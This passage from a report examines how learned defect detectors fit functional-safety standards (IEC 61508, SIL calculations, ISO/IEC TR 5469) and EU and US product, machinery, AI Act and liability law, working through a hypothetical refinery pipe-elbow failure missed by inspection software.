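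The comparison with the network's own confidence is also not decisive. On their weaker network, Dong and colleagues found that low confidence identified only 2 of 19 missed defects, while the basic version of their method identified 10. But their confidence cut-off sent back only 15 parts and their own method sent back 74, so a stricter cut-off might have closed some of the gap. By the arithmetic of blind tests, catching 14 of 14 misses supports a catch rate of at least about 81%, at 95% statistical confidence.

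## Certifying a learned safety function: functional safety standards and EU product rules

At Ringhals, a person still judged every region that the software flagged. An automatic shutdown leaves no time for that. If the pressure in a reactor climbs too far, a sensor, a controller and a valve have to stop the process by themselves, so engineers must estimate beforehand how often these components will fail. The main standard for such safety functions dates from 1998, and a learned detector fits it badly. European product law separately determines whether an outside body has to assess the detector before anyone sells it.

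### Four levels of reliability

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) matter most in process plants. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that manufacturers use IEC 61508 to develop and certify equipment for any industry. Plant owners and their engineering contractors use IEC 61511 to combine that equipment into safety functions and keep them working.

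Both standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Most safety functions in process plants have to act less than once a year. Their level depends on the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
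| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A company chooses a level by comparing how often a dangerous event would happen without protection to how often it is willing to accept one. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in 5 years, and the company accepts once in 10,000 years, so it must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. A single SIL 3 function could do that. So could a SIL 2 function that fails once in 100 demands, together with a different safety device that fails once in 20.

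The level also determines how strictly engineers must work, including how much backup hardware they install and how they write and check the software.

### Adding a detector that misses one hazard in ten

The usual calculation covers faults that nobody notices, such as a shutdown valve that has rusted open. Staff look for these faults with regular proof tests and repair what they find. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* derives the formula. If such faults occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that a device has failed t years after its last test is about λt. That chance rises from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, where τ is the time between tests, so the average is λτ/2.

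Suppose a shutdown system's hardware has 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year and staff test it yearly. Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

Suppose a learned detector has to recognize the hazard before the hardware can act, and it misses 10% of real hazards. The function works only if both the detector and the hardware work, which happens in 0.90 × 0.995 = 89.55% of cases. The probability of failure is 0.1045, and the risk reduction is about 9.6, just short of SIL 1.

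| Detector's miss rate | Proof tests | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | Yearly | 0.005 | 200 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | Yearly | 0.1045 | 9.6 | Below SIL 1 |
| 10% | Monthly | 0.1004 | 9.96 | Below SIL 1 |
| 1% | Yearly | 0.015 | 67 | SIL 1 |
| 0.5% | Yearly | 0.00998 | 100 | SIL 2, barely |

Testing the hardware more often hardly helps, because the detector causes nearly all the failures. The vendor would need a miss rate of about 0.5% or less to get back into the SIL 2 band. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a blind test of 598 independent hazards without a miss. A plant that needs the function less than once a year would take about six centuries to supply that many, so the vendor has to use staged or simulated hazards. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (2024) applies the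 same failure limits to image classifiers.

### A miss that repeats

The formula assumes that failures happen at random times and that testing and repair make the device as good as new. Neither assumption holds for a detector that cannot recognize a certain kind of leak. The detector has had this fault since installation, and it will pass every proof test that uses a kind it does recognize.

A detector that always misses the same kind of leak has what engineers call a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines this as a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can remove. A detector that missed 10% of leaks at random would miss the same leak twice in a row only 1% of the time. If that 10% were instead all one kind of leak, the detector would miss those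 leaks on every inspection. It would give almost no protection to a plant where that kind of leak is the main danger, and adding more copies of the same model would not help.

Ordinary software has systematic failures too, because a programming error recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 therefore requires careful methods for writing and testing software, and it requires estimated failure rates only for random hardware failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that careful methods are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

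A strict IEC 61508 calculation would therefore leave out the detector's 10% miss rate and give a figure of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, though an assessor might still reject the detector for other reasons. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, offers a better method, which adds a term for failures that no proof test reveals. For instance, staff who test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port may not notice that its main opening is blocked. Adding the 10% miss rate in this way gives 0.005 + 0.10 = 0.105.

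SINTEF also criticizes manufacturers for predicting failure rates that are a tenth or less of what plants experience. One reason is that manufacturers leave out failures they can attribute to operation rather than their equipment. The vendor of a learned detector could do the same by quoting the hardware failure rate and blaming each miss on the customer's unusual data.

### Two layers that share a sensor

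Companies multiply together the failure probabilities of their protection layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a shutdown system has three sensors, a controller and two valves. If every device fails independently, the system's probability of failure on demand is 0.00075, in the SIL 3 band. If 5% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures disable all devices of that type at once, the probability rises to 0.0022, in the SIL 2 band.

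A learned detector that reads the plant's existing instruments can create the same problem between layers. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection. An automatic shutdown fails on 1% of demands, 0.8% because the level sensor sticks and 0.2% because the controller or valve fails. The operator adds a learned detector that reads the same level sensor and warns control-room staff, but assumes it will prevent nine out of ten of the overflows that the shutdown misses.

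| | Chance that all protection fails | Overflow once in |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown alone | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| With the detector, assuming independence | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| With the detector, shared sensor | 0.008 + 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0082 | about 1,200 years |

The detector reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.2 instead of 10, so a careful company would give it no credit as a separate layer. It would deserve more credit if it also used independent data, such as the flow into the tank, which could have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

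Credit is also limited if the detector runs inside the plant's ordinary control system. Lundteigen explains that engineers credit that system with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and with no reduction if it caused the dangerous event.

Two learned detectors can share blind spots even if they use different sensors. All eight detectors in Zhang's comparison missed most readings from the same three faults. A vendor should have to show that two detectors miss different hazards before multiplying their 10% miss rates and advertising a combined rate of 1%.

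### What the standards allow

Experts disagree about whether the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, allows machine learning at all. Lundteigen writes that it does not. The chip maker Analog Devices writes in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Even on that reading, a company that used a learned system in a SIL 2 function would have to justify it.

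Lundteigen gives four reasons why a learned safety function is hard to certify. Its specification is only implicit in its training data. Nobody can review its code as they would an ordinary program's. It is too opaque to verify fully, and it may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete.

Engineers raised similar objections in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays. They said software was harder to understand, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry responded by developing IEC 61508. The current objections may prove temporary too, but many of the standard's software rules depend on engineers being able to read the program, as they can with a controller.

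In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies each use of AI by its role in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can make decisions automatically through AI | Flame detector that closes a fuel valve |
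| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Software that checks whether a shutdown valve is slowing down |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | Tool that helps to write shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Tool that helps to write valve diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Anomaly detector that prompts staff to act before a shutdown is needed |
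| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Energy forecast on an isolated computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would suffice. For Class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. An image-reading neural network would usually be Class II at best.

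An inspection tool that only advises probably belongs at level C, because missing a corroded pipe makes it more likely that the plant will need its safety functions. ISO/IEC describes this level as including AI that adds protection and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If an operator uses the tool to justify fewer inspections, the tool's failure may become critical, in which case it no longer fits that description.

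TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts still use such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. Ladkin also criticizes the report because its model of AI does not describe adaptive controllers, which may keep learning while they control a machine. This matters less for inspection, because the report's model fits image classifiers fairly well.

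ISO and the IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The specification covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a document to use with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

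The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on April 11, 2026. In June, ELISA (2026), a project on open-source software in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft.

The specification may also affect systems too weak to earn a SIL, like the detector that misses 10% of hazards. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) reports that some people want only light rules below SIL 1. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thinks developers of such systems should still have to manage their requirements and prove that the concept works, and says the group's work is heading that way. Kindermann adds that a company using AI in a safety function today would have to defend that choice, but might one day have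 to defend not using it.

IEC 61508 is also getting a new edition, expected in early 2027 according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The part on software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, reached the formal approval stage on June 1, 2026. IEC lists a separate annex on "data driven systems" among the changes, but the 2010 edition used that phrase for ordinary software that engineers configure with data, so the annex may contain little about machine learning.

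### When an outside body must assess the product

IEC 61508 is not law, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that it is not harmonised under any EU directive. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the EU requirements that standard covers, but a SIL certificate under IEC 61508 does not create this presumption.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a short list of products requires assessment by an independent organization called a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the assessment then covers only those systems. The manufacturer can have the notified body examine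 a sample of the design, approve and monitor its quality system, or check each unit.

The rule therefore applies only if a system has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, performs a safety function, and is part of a machine or a safety component for one. Compressors, pumps and cranes are machines, but storage tanks, pipelines and overhead lines generally are not, because they have no powered moving parts. A learned system that stops a compressor when it detects dangerous vibration could need outside assessment, but the same model would not if it only sent a report to a maintenance planner.

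It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that its developers freeze before sale, as EPRI requires in its proposed qualification process. A vendor could argue that it does not. The regulation's rules on risk assessment lend this some support, since they refer to changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends to happen after the sale. The counterargument is that developers cannot fully specify even a frozen model's behaviour, which is the main reason for wanting an outside check. If the vendors' argument prevails, few industrial detectors will need an outside check, because operators of hazardous plants rarely want a safety system that keeps changing.

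The regulation also requires certain learned safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep the data for a year. These records would help investigators after a sudden failure, but much less with a slow crack that a model had been classifying as sound for five years.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The Act applies to energy and process companies in two ways.

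The Act's list of high-risk uses has an entry for AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry can therefore cover AI for gas pipelines and power lines, but it does not include refineries, chemical plants or crude oil pipelines. If Line 6B had been in Europe, a learned crack classifier for it would not have been high-risk under this entry.

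The Act also covers AI safety components of products that need outside assessment under certain EU product laws. In the 2024 text, these included the laws on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. This rule could affect a refinery that bought, for example, a pressure vessel with a learned system as its safety device.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed both sets of duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and August 2, 2028 for products. The amendment also made other changes, so companies should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 classifications.

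Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The vendor must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act does not specify which measure to use. A vendor could conceivably quote precision and leave out the miss rate, as in the published figures for PG&E's Waldo.

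For energy and water systems on the list, the vendor carries out the assessment itself. A learned safety component in a city's gas network therefore needs no check by an outside body, while a learned device that stops a compressor does if the Machinery Regulation covers it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) argued that the law might let AI into an industry where IEC 61508 had kept it out. That has not clearly happened yet, because the Act does not change what a SIL assessor will accept.

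### A refinery tool that only advises

Some inspection tools seem to fall outside both the Machinery Regulation's third-party assessment and the AI Act's high-risk rules, even though a miss could kill people. One example is a learned system that reads ultrasonic scans of refinery pipes and shows engineers which ones look too thin. The Machinery Regulation's assessment does not apply because the system is not part of a machine and does not shut anything down. Refineries are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the system is not a safety component of a product that the Act covers.

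The answer could be different for a company that supplies gas or electricity. The Act's 2024 definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whether or not it acts automatically. The preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A tool that looks for corrosion on gas pipelines could meet that definition.

The vendor might then rely on an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve on work a person has already finished or prepare material for a person to assess. The exception would suit software that rechecks photographs of power lines after an inspector has reviewed them all, but would poorly fit software that selects the only photographs an inspector will see.

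These rules give vendors an odd incentive to put a person between the model and the equipment. A vendor may need outside assessment if it connects its model directly to a compressor's shutdown, but probably won't if it shows the same output to a staff member who nearly always follows it. Neither law makes this requirement depend on whether that person could catch a wrong output.

A European refinery still has duties under the Seveso III Directive, the EU's rules on major accident hazards. The operator must meet the directive's "all measures necessary" duty, which applied at Buncefield, and be able to prove to the authorities that it has done so. The operator must therefore show that the inspection tool was good enough for the way it was used. The directive does not cover long-distance pipelines outside such sites, so a crude oil pipeline like the one at Marshall would fall mainly under national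 pipeline law.

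## One missed corrosion finding under EU and US liability law

Liability law also covers tools that need no approval under the rules above. The legal claim in this section is invented, but the laws and court decisions are real.

### The elbow

In January 2027 an imaginary refinery buys software that reads ultrasonic scans of pipe walls. In March an inspection contractor scans a unit with 1,200 pipe elbows. One elbow has been in service for eight years. Its wall was 0.32 inch thick when new, and the minimum safe thickness is 0.11 inch. Corrosion has thinned a coin-sized patch beside a weld to 0.12 inch. The scan shows the patch, but the software treats the low readings as noise and reports 0.29 inch. The contractor's inspector, who opens only the scans the software flags, signs the report.

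Engineers estimate a pipe's remaining life by dividing the metal it can still afford to lose by the yearly corrosion rate.

| | Software's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wall thickness | 0.29 inch | 0.12 inch |
| Average loss per year | 0.00375 inch | 0.025 inch |
| Metal left above the minimum | 0.18 inch | 0.01 inch |
| Remaining life | 48 years | about 5 months |

The American Petroleum Institute's piping code, API 570, allows at most five years between thickness measurements on the most hazardous pipes, so the refinery schedules the next measurement for 2032. In March 2031, with about 0.02 inch of metal left, the elbow bursts and the escaping vapor catches fire. The fire injures a refinery employee, a contractor's scaffolder and a neighbor, burns the neighbor's house, and destroys a delivery company's warehouse.

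Real elbows have failed in a similar way. One that ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery in June 2019 had thinned to about 0.012 inch, according to the Chemical Safety Board. Inspectors had never measured that elbow's thickness, although they had measured other parts of the same piping.

### A European claim against the vendor

If the refinery is in Germany, the injured people could sue the vendor under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). They would have to prove a defect, their damage and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

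The directive covers products first sold or used in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on December 9 under neither directive, because the old one covered only products marketed before that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany published its law on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed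 a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). A directive does not by itself give people rights against a private company. In a country that is late, the injured neighbor would therefore have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

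The vendor might first argue that it sold information, which is not a product under the directive. Services as such are not products either, but software now is, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The vendor could say that its list of wall thicknesses was also just information. However, the newspaper printed the same words for every reader, while the software calculated a wrong answer from this elbow's scan. The directive's preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits a miss well.

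The vendor's argument would be stronger if the inspection contractor had built the software and given the refinery only reports. Even then, the contractor would probably count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the rules apply from the first commercial use. A refinery could also count as a manufacturer if it retrained the vendor's model without the vendor's consent, and this changed the model's performance and raised the risk in ways the vendor had not foreseen.

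### When a miss is a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. Inspection software has much the same purpose, although it warns an engineer instead of a household.

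This is one factor among several, so a miss does not automatically prove a defect. If it did, every detector would be defective, because none finds everything. If the software finds 95% of elbows that are too thin and the unit has 40 of them, it can be expected to miss two. The vendor would point to the 95% in its manual, but under the directive a warning cannot make an otherwise unsafe product safe. A court might ask whether a competent analyst would have seen the patch in the same scan. If so, the vendor would struggle to explain why the public should expect less from the software.

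The claimants would have a stronger case if the software repeated the miss. Suppose an expert tests it on 30 scans of thin patches beside welds and it classifies 24 as noise. Every copy of that version would have the same flaw. Courts may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. One lost case could expose the vendor to claims from every refinery that used that version.

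### Getting the evidence

The neighbor has no access to the scan, the score or the vendor's tests. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product is defective.

The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. So if the neighbor sues only the vendor, and the scans are on the refinery's computers, the presumption does not help. It may also be unclear whether a court can order the vendor to run the 2027 version again on the old scan. The preamble mentions documents that a defendant creates by compiling or classifying existing evidence, but a new run produces a new result. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025),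 in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated in August 2026, report that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland's draft limits orders to the way existing evidence is presented.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, including rules on keeping logs, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Neither ground is likely to help the claimant, because the refinery's tool probably falls outside the rules that require logs, and a missed finding is not an obvious malfunction when the software ran normally and produced a neat report.

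The most useful presumption applies to technically complex cases. If a claimant would still have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The preamble names machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The vendor can still try to rebut the presumption.

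Causation may be the harder part, because the software did not corrode the elbow. The neighbor has to show that a correct flag would have led the refinery to replace it in time. Suppose that, of the last 50 elbows flagged as too thin, the refinery replaced only 30 within four years. A flag would then have had about a 60% chance of preventing the fire. German judges normally have to be nearly certain of a fact, so 60% would fail without the presumption, but it might be enough to show that the link is "likely".

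The vendor's defense is therefore stronger if the refinery ignored warnings. But if the court finds that the missed corrosion and the refinery's poor maintenance both contributed to the harm, the vendor still owes the neighbor the full amount. The vendor can then try to recover part of the money from the refinery under national law.

### Updates and undiscoverable flaws

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The vendor loses that defense for software it still controls, and the ability to send out updates counts as control. The directive does not oblige a vendor to supply updates. But if the refinery switches to a more corrosive crude oil in 2029 and the model becomes less accurate, a vendor that could have supplied an update needed for safety cannot argue that the defect arose later.

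The preamble excuses a manufacturer when the owner does not install a safety update. A refinery might have a good reason to refuse an update. For example, if its inspection system was qualified with a frozen model, as EPRI proposes for nuclear inspections, a new version would invalidate the qualification. The vendor would then have a decent defense, and the neighbor would have to seek compensation from the refinery.

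Suppose the vendor finds the blind spot in 2028 and releases a better version, but does not tell customers to rerun their old scans. The new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. German courts have long required manufacturers to monitor their products in use and warn users about dangers that emerge, so the vendor's silence could support a separate negligence claim.

The vendor might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defense if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to reveal the defect, regardless of what the vendor knew. The defense looks weak here because engineers already know that neural networks miss flaws unlike their training examples, and a blind test with thin patches beside welds would have exposed the problem. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the old version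 of this defense in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The danger of such cracks was well known, even if the bottler could not have found that particular one.

Germany's new law keeps the defense for undiscoverable flaws. Finland does not allow it, according to Reed Smith, so the same vendor could lose there even if its flaw was undiscoverable.

An injured person must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to sue usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. If the elbow had lasted until 2038, the claim against the vendor would have expired before the fire. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so the vendor and the claimants might argue over whether a later retraining of the software counted as one.

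### Who has to look elsewhere

Only people can claim under the directive, so the refinery cannot use it to recover the cost of its damaged unit from the vendor, and the delivery company cannot use it to recover the cost of its warehouse. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is also excluded, so a self-employed mechanic could claim for a burned family car but not for a burned workshop. An accident insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim against the vendor.

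The directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions already cover it. It would therefore mostly not apply to a miss by software like the system at Ringhals.

The neighbor may find it easier to recover damages from the refinery than from the vendor. Germany's Environmental Liability Act makes operators of listed plants, including refineries, pay for harm that spreads through air, water or soil, without proof of fault. It caps the total at €85 million for injuries and the same again for property, although a negligence claim is not capped. Employees receive benefits from German accident insurance instead, and cannot sue their employer unless it caused the accident deliberately.

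The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue over negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. The directive would have given limited help to the people hurt when this elbow failed. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, which the refinery's tool probably is not, and for other systems the easier proof depended on a judge finding that the link between fault and output was excessively hard to establish. The withdrawal still matters for a claim that the refinery relied carelessly on the software, because the product rules apply only to manufacturers and sellers.

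### Negligent inspection in the United States

If the elbow were in a US refinery, state law would govern most of the claims. The neighbor would usually start with negligence, arguing that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. The refinery clearly owes its neighbors a duty, but the inspection contractor could argue that it worked for the refinery and promised the neighbor nothing.

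American courts rejected a broad version of that reply long ago. In 1890 a New Jersey court held that a company that had agreed to inspect a boiler could be liable to the owner of a neighboring property damaged when the boiler exploded. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, now states the rule. Someone who undertakes services for another, and should recognize that a third person's safety depends on them, can be liable to that person for carelessness if one of three conditions holds:

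- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the inspector had taken over a duty that the customer owed to the third person
- the harm happened because the customer or the third person relied on the inspection

The first condition is hard to meet, because missing a patch of corrosion leaves the pipe as dangerous as it was before the inspection. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982), the plaintiffs blamed a tanker explosion in Philadelphia on a careless Coast Guard inspection, but a federal appeals court held that merely failing to find a hazard does not increase the risk. The neighbor would need evidence that the clean report changed what the refinery did, for example that its engineers dropped a plan to measure the elbow again in 2028.

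The neighbor's best argument is reliance, since the refinery put off its next measurement to 2032 because the report showed 48 years of remaining life. If the contractor ran the whole inspection program, the neighbor could also argue that it took over the refinery's duty, but many courts accept this only when the inspector replaced the customer's own safety work instead of adding to it.

The neighbor must also show that the contractor was careless. Common practice is not a complete defense, even if everyone in the industry reads only the flagged scans. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs did without them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could decide that someone should have looked at a random sample of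 the unflagged scans, which would have taken a few hours.

A company that inspects out of its own financial interest can also be liable. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corporation* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable for careless safety inspections of a construction hoist that fell with workers on it. Many states later passed laws protecting workers' compensation insurers from such suits, partly because insurers might otherwise stop inspecting.

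### Whether US law treats the software as a product

A claim against the vendor would be simpler if the software were a product, because sellers of defective products can be liable even if they were not negligent. American law has no general rule on whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property, but other things can count if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

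Two appeals court decisions suggest how a US court might treat corrosion software. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court treated a printed flight chart as a defective product, although the error came from the government's landing procedure, not the company that drew the chart. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. It distinguished charts, which it compared to a compass, from the ideas in a book, and said that software that fails to give the result it was designed for might be a product. Corrosion software is closer to the chart, since an engineer uses its numbers as measurements. *Brocklesby* could also hurt a vendor that blames its training data, because the chart company could not escape liability by pointing to the source of the error.

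Courts have recently become more willing to consider whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. That ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. A tool that a vendor adapted for one refinery would be harder to call a product than an app sold to millions.

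Whether the software counts as a product may matter less than lawyers' arguments suggest. In many states, a claim over a defective design requires evidence of a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm, such as a lower threshold for flagging corrosion near welds. Providing that evidence comes close to proving negligence. Product status would still help claimants recover from sellers who did not design the software. It would not help the refinery, which usually has to rely on its contract to recover its own financial losses.

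### Workers and the missing defendant

Workers' compensation usually prevents the injured refinery employee from suing the refinery, as at Longview, so the employee would naturally sue the vendor and the contractor instead. If the refinery had used its own inspector, most states would protect the inspector from being sued too, leaving only the vendor. The scaffolder, who works for another company, could often sue the refinery. In Texas, however, the state Supreme Court held in *Entergy Gulf States v. Summers* (2009) that a plant owner that arranges compensation insurance for a contractor's workers can have the same protection as their employer.

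The vendor's share can depend heavily on how a state divides responsibility. Suppose the employee's losses are $10 million, and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the refinery, 25% on the contractor and 15% on the vendor.

| State's rule | Contractor's bill | Vendor's bill | Left uncollected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defendant can be made to pay everything | up to $10 million | up to $10 million | $0 |
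| Separate shares, with the refinery's share counted | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Separate shares, with the refinery left out | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | $0 |

These figures leave out compensation benefits, which the insurer can often reclaim from any damages. In the first row, a vendor with 15% of the blame could also have to pay the share of an employer with 60%. In the second row, most of the loss stays with the worker. For manufacturers, the EU directive works like the first row, which is one reason a small vendor may face more risk in Europe than its fee justifies.

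### The certifier

An independent body might have certified the vendor's quality system. Europe's leading case on certifiers' liability concerns breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled implants with industrial silicone while the German body TÜV Rheinland approved and monitored its quality system. PIP became insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

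In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to do everything necessary to find out. The court left damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence. In 2020, however, the German court decided in a related case that certifiers can in principle owe damages to patients, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

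Applied by analogy, the ruling would protect a certifier that checked the vendor's paperwork competently and heard of no problems, but it would offer much less protection if three refineries had complained about missed corrosion patches beside welds. Certifiers might respond by not asking customers about misses, which would be bad for safety.

US courts have allowed similar claims. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a suit against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved a fire extinguisher that exploded. Both kinds of claim require fault. A certifier whose tests showed that the software found all 29 thin patches would have a good defense if at least one of those patches was beside a weld.

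### Contracts and insurance

Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. If a refinery pays $40 million to injured people and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, the refinery can recover at most 0.5% of its payments from the vendor. Inspection companies often add that their reports are opinions, which the customer uses at its own risk.

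These clauses bind the companies that signed them but not the neighbor. Under the EU directive, no contract or national law can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person. A cap therefore affects only how the companies divide the cost among themselves. A vendor with bargaining power could even require the refinery to reimburse it for any damages it pays to injured people.

The directive gives some extra protection to a small software company whose model is built into another manufacturer's product, such as an ultrasonic scanner. The scanner's manufacturer cannot recover its losses from the software company if the manufacturer agreed to waive that right. According to Freeman and colleagues, the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and Germany's government considered ordinary contract law sufficient. The rule would not cover the refinery, because it bought a tool and did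 not build one into a product.

Courts may also set a cap aside when a company has been reckless. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms in a Manhattan skyscraper received signals of a real fire, but its dispatcher ignored them, wrongly believing the system was out of service. New York's highest court held that the contract could not protect the company from liability for gross negligence. Under similar reasoning, one unexplained miss would not remove the vendor's cap, but a vendor that knew its model failed to flag thin patches beside welds, and kept selling it without a warning, could lose the cap.

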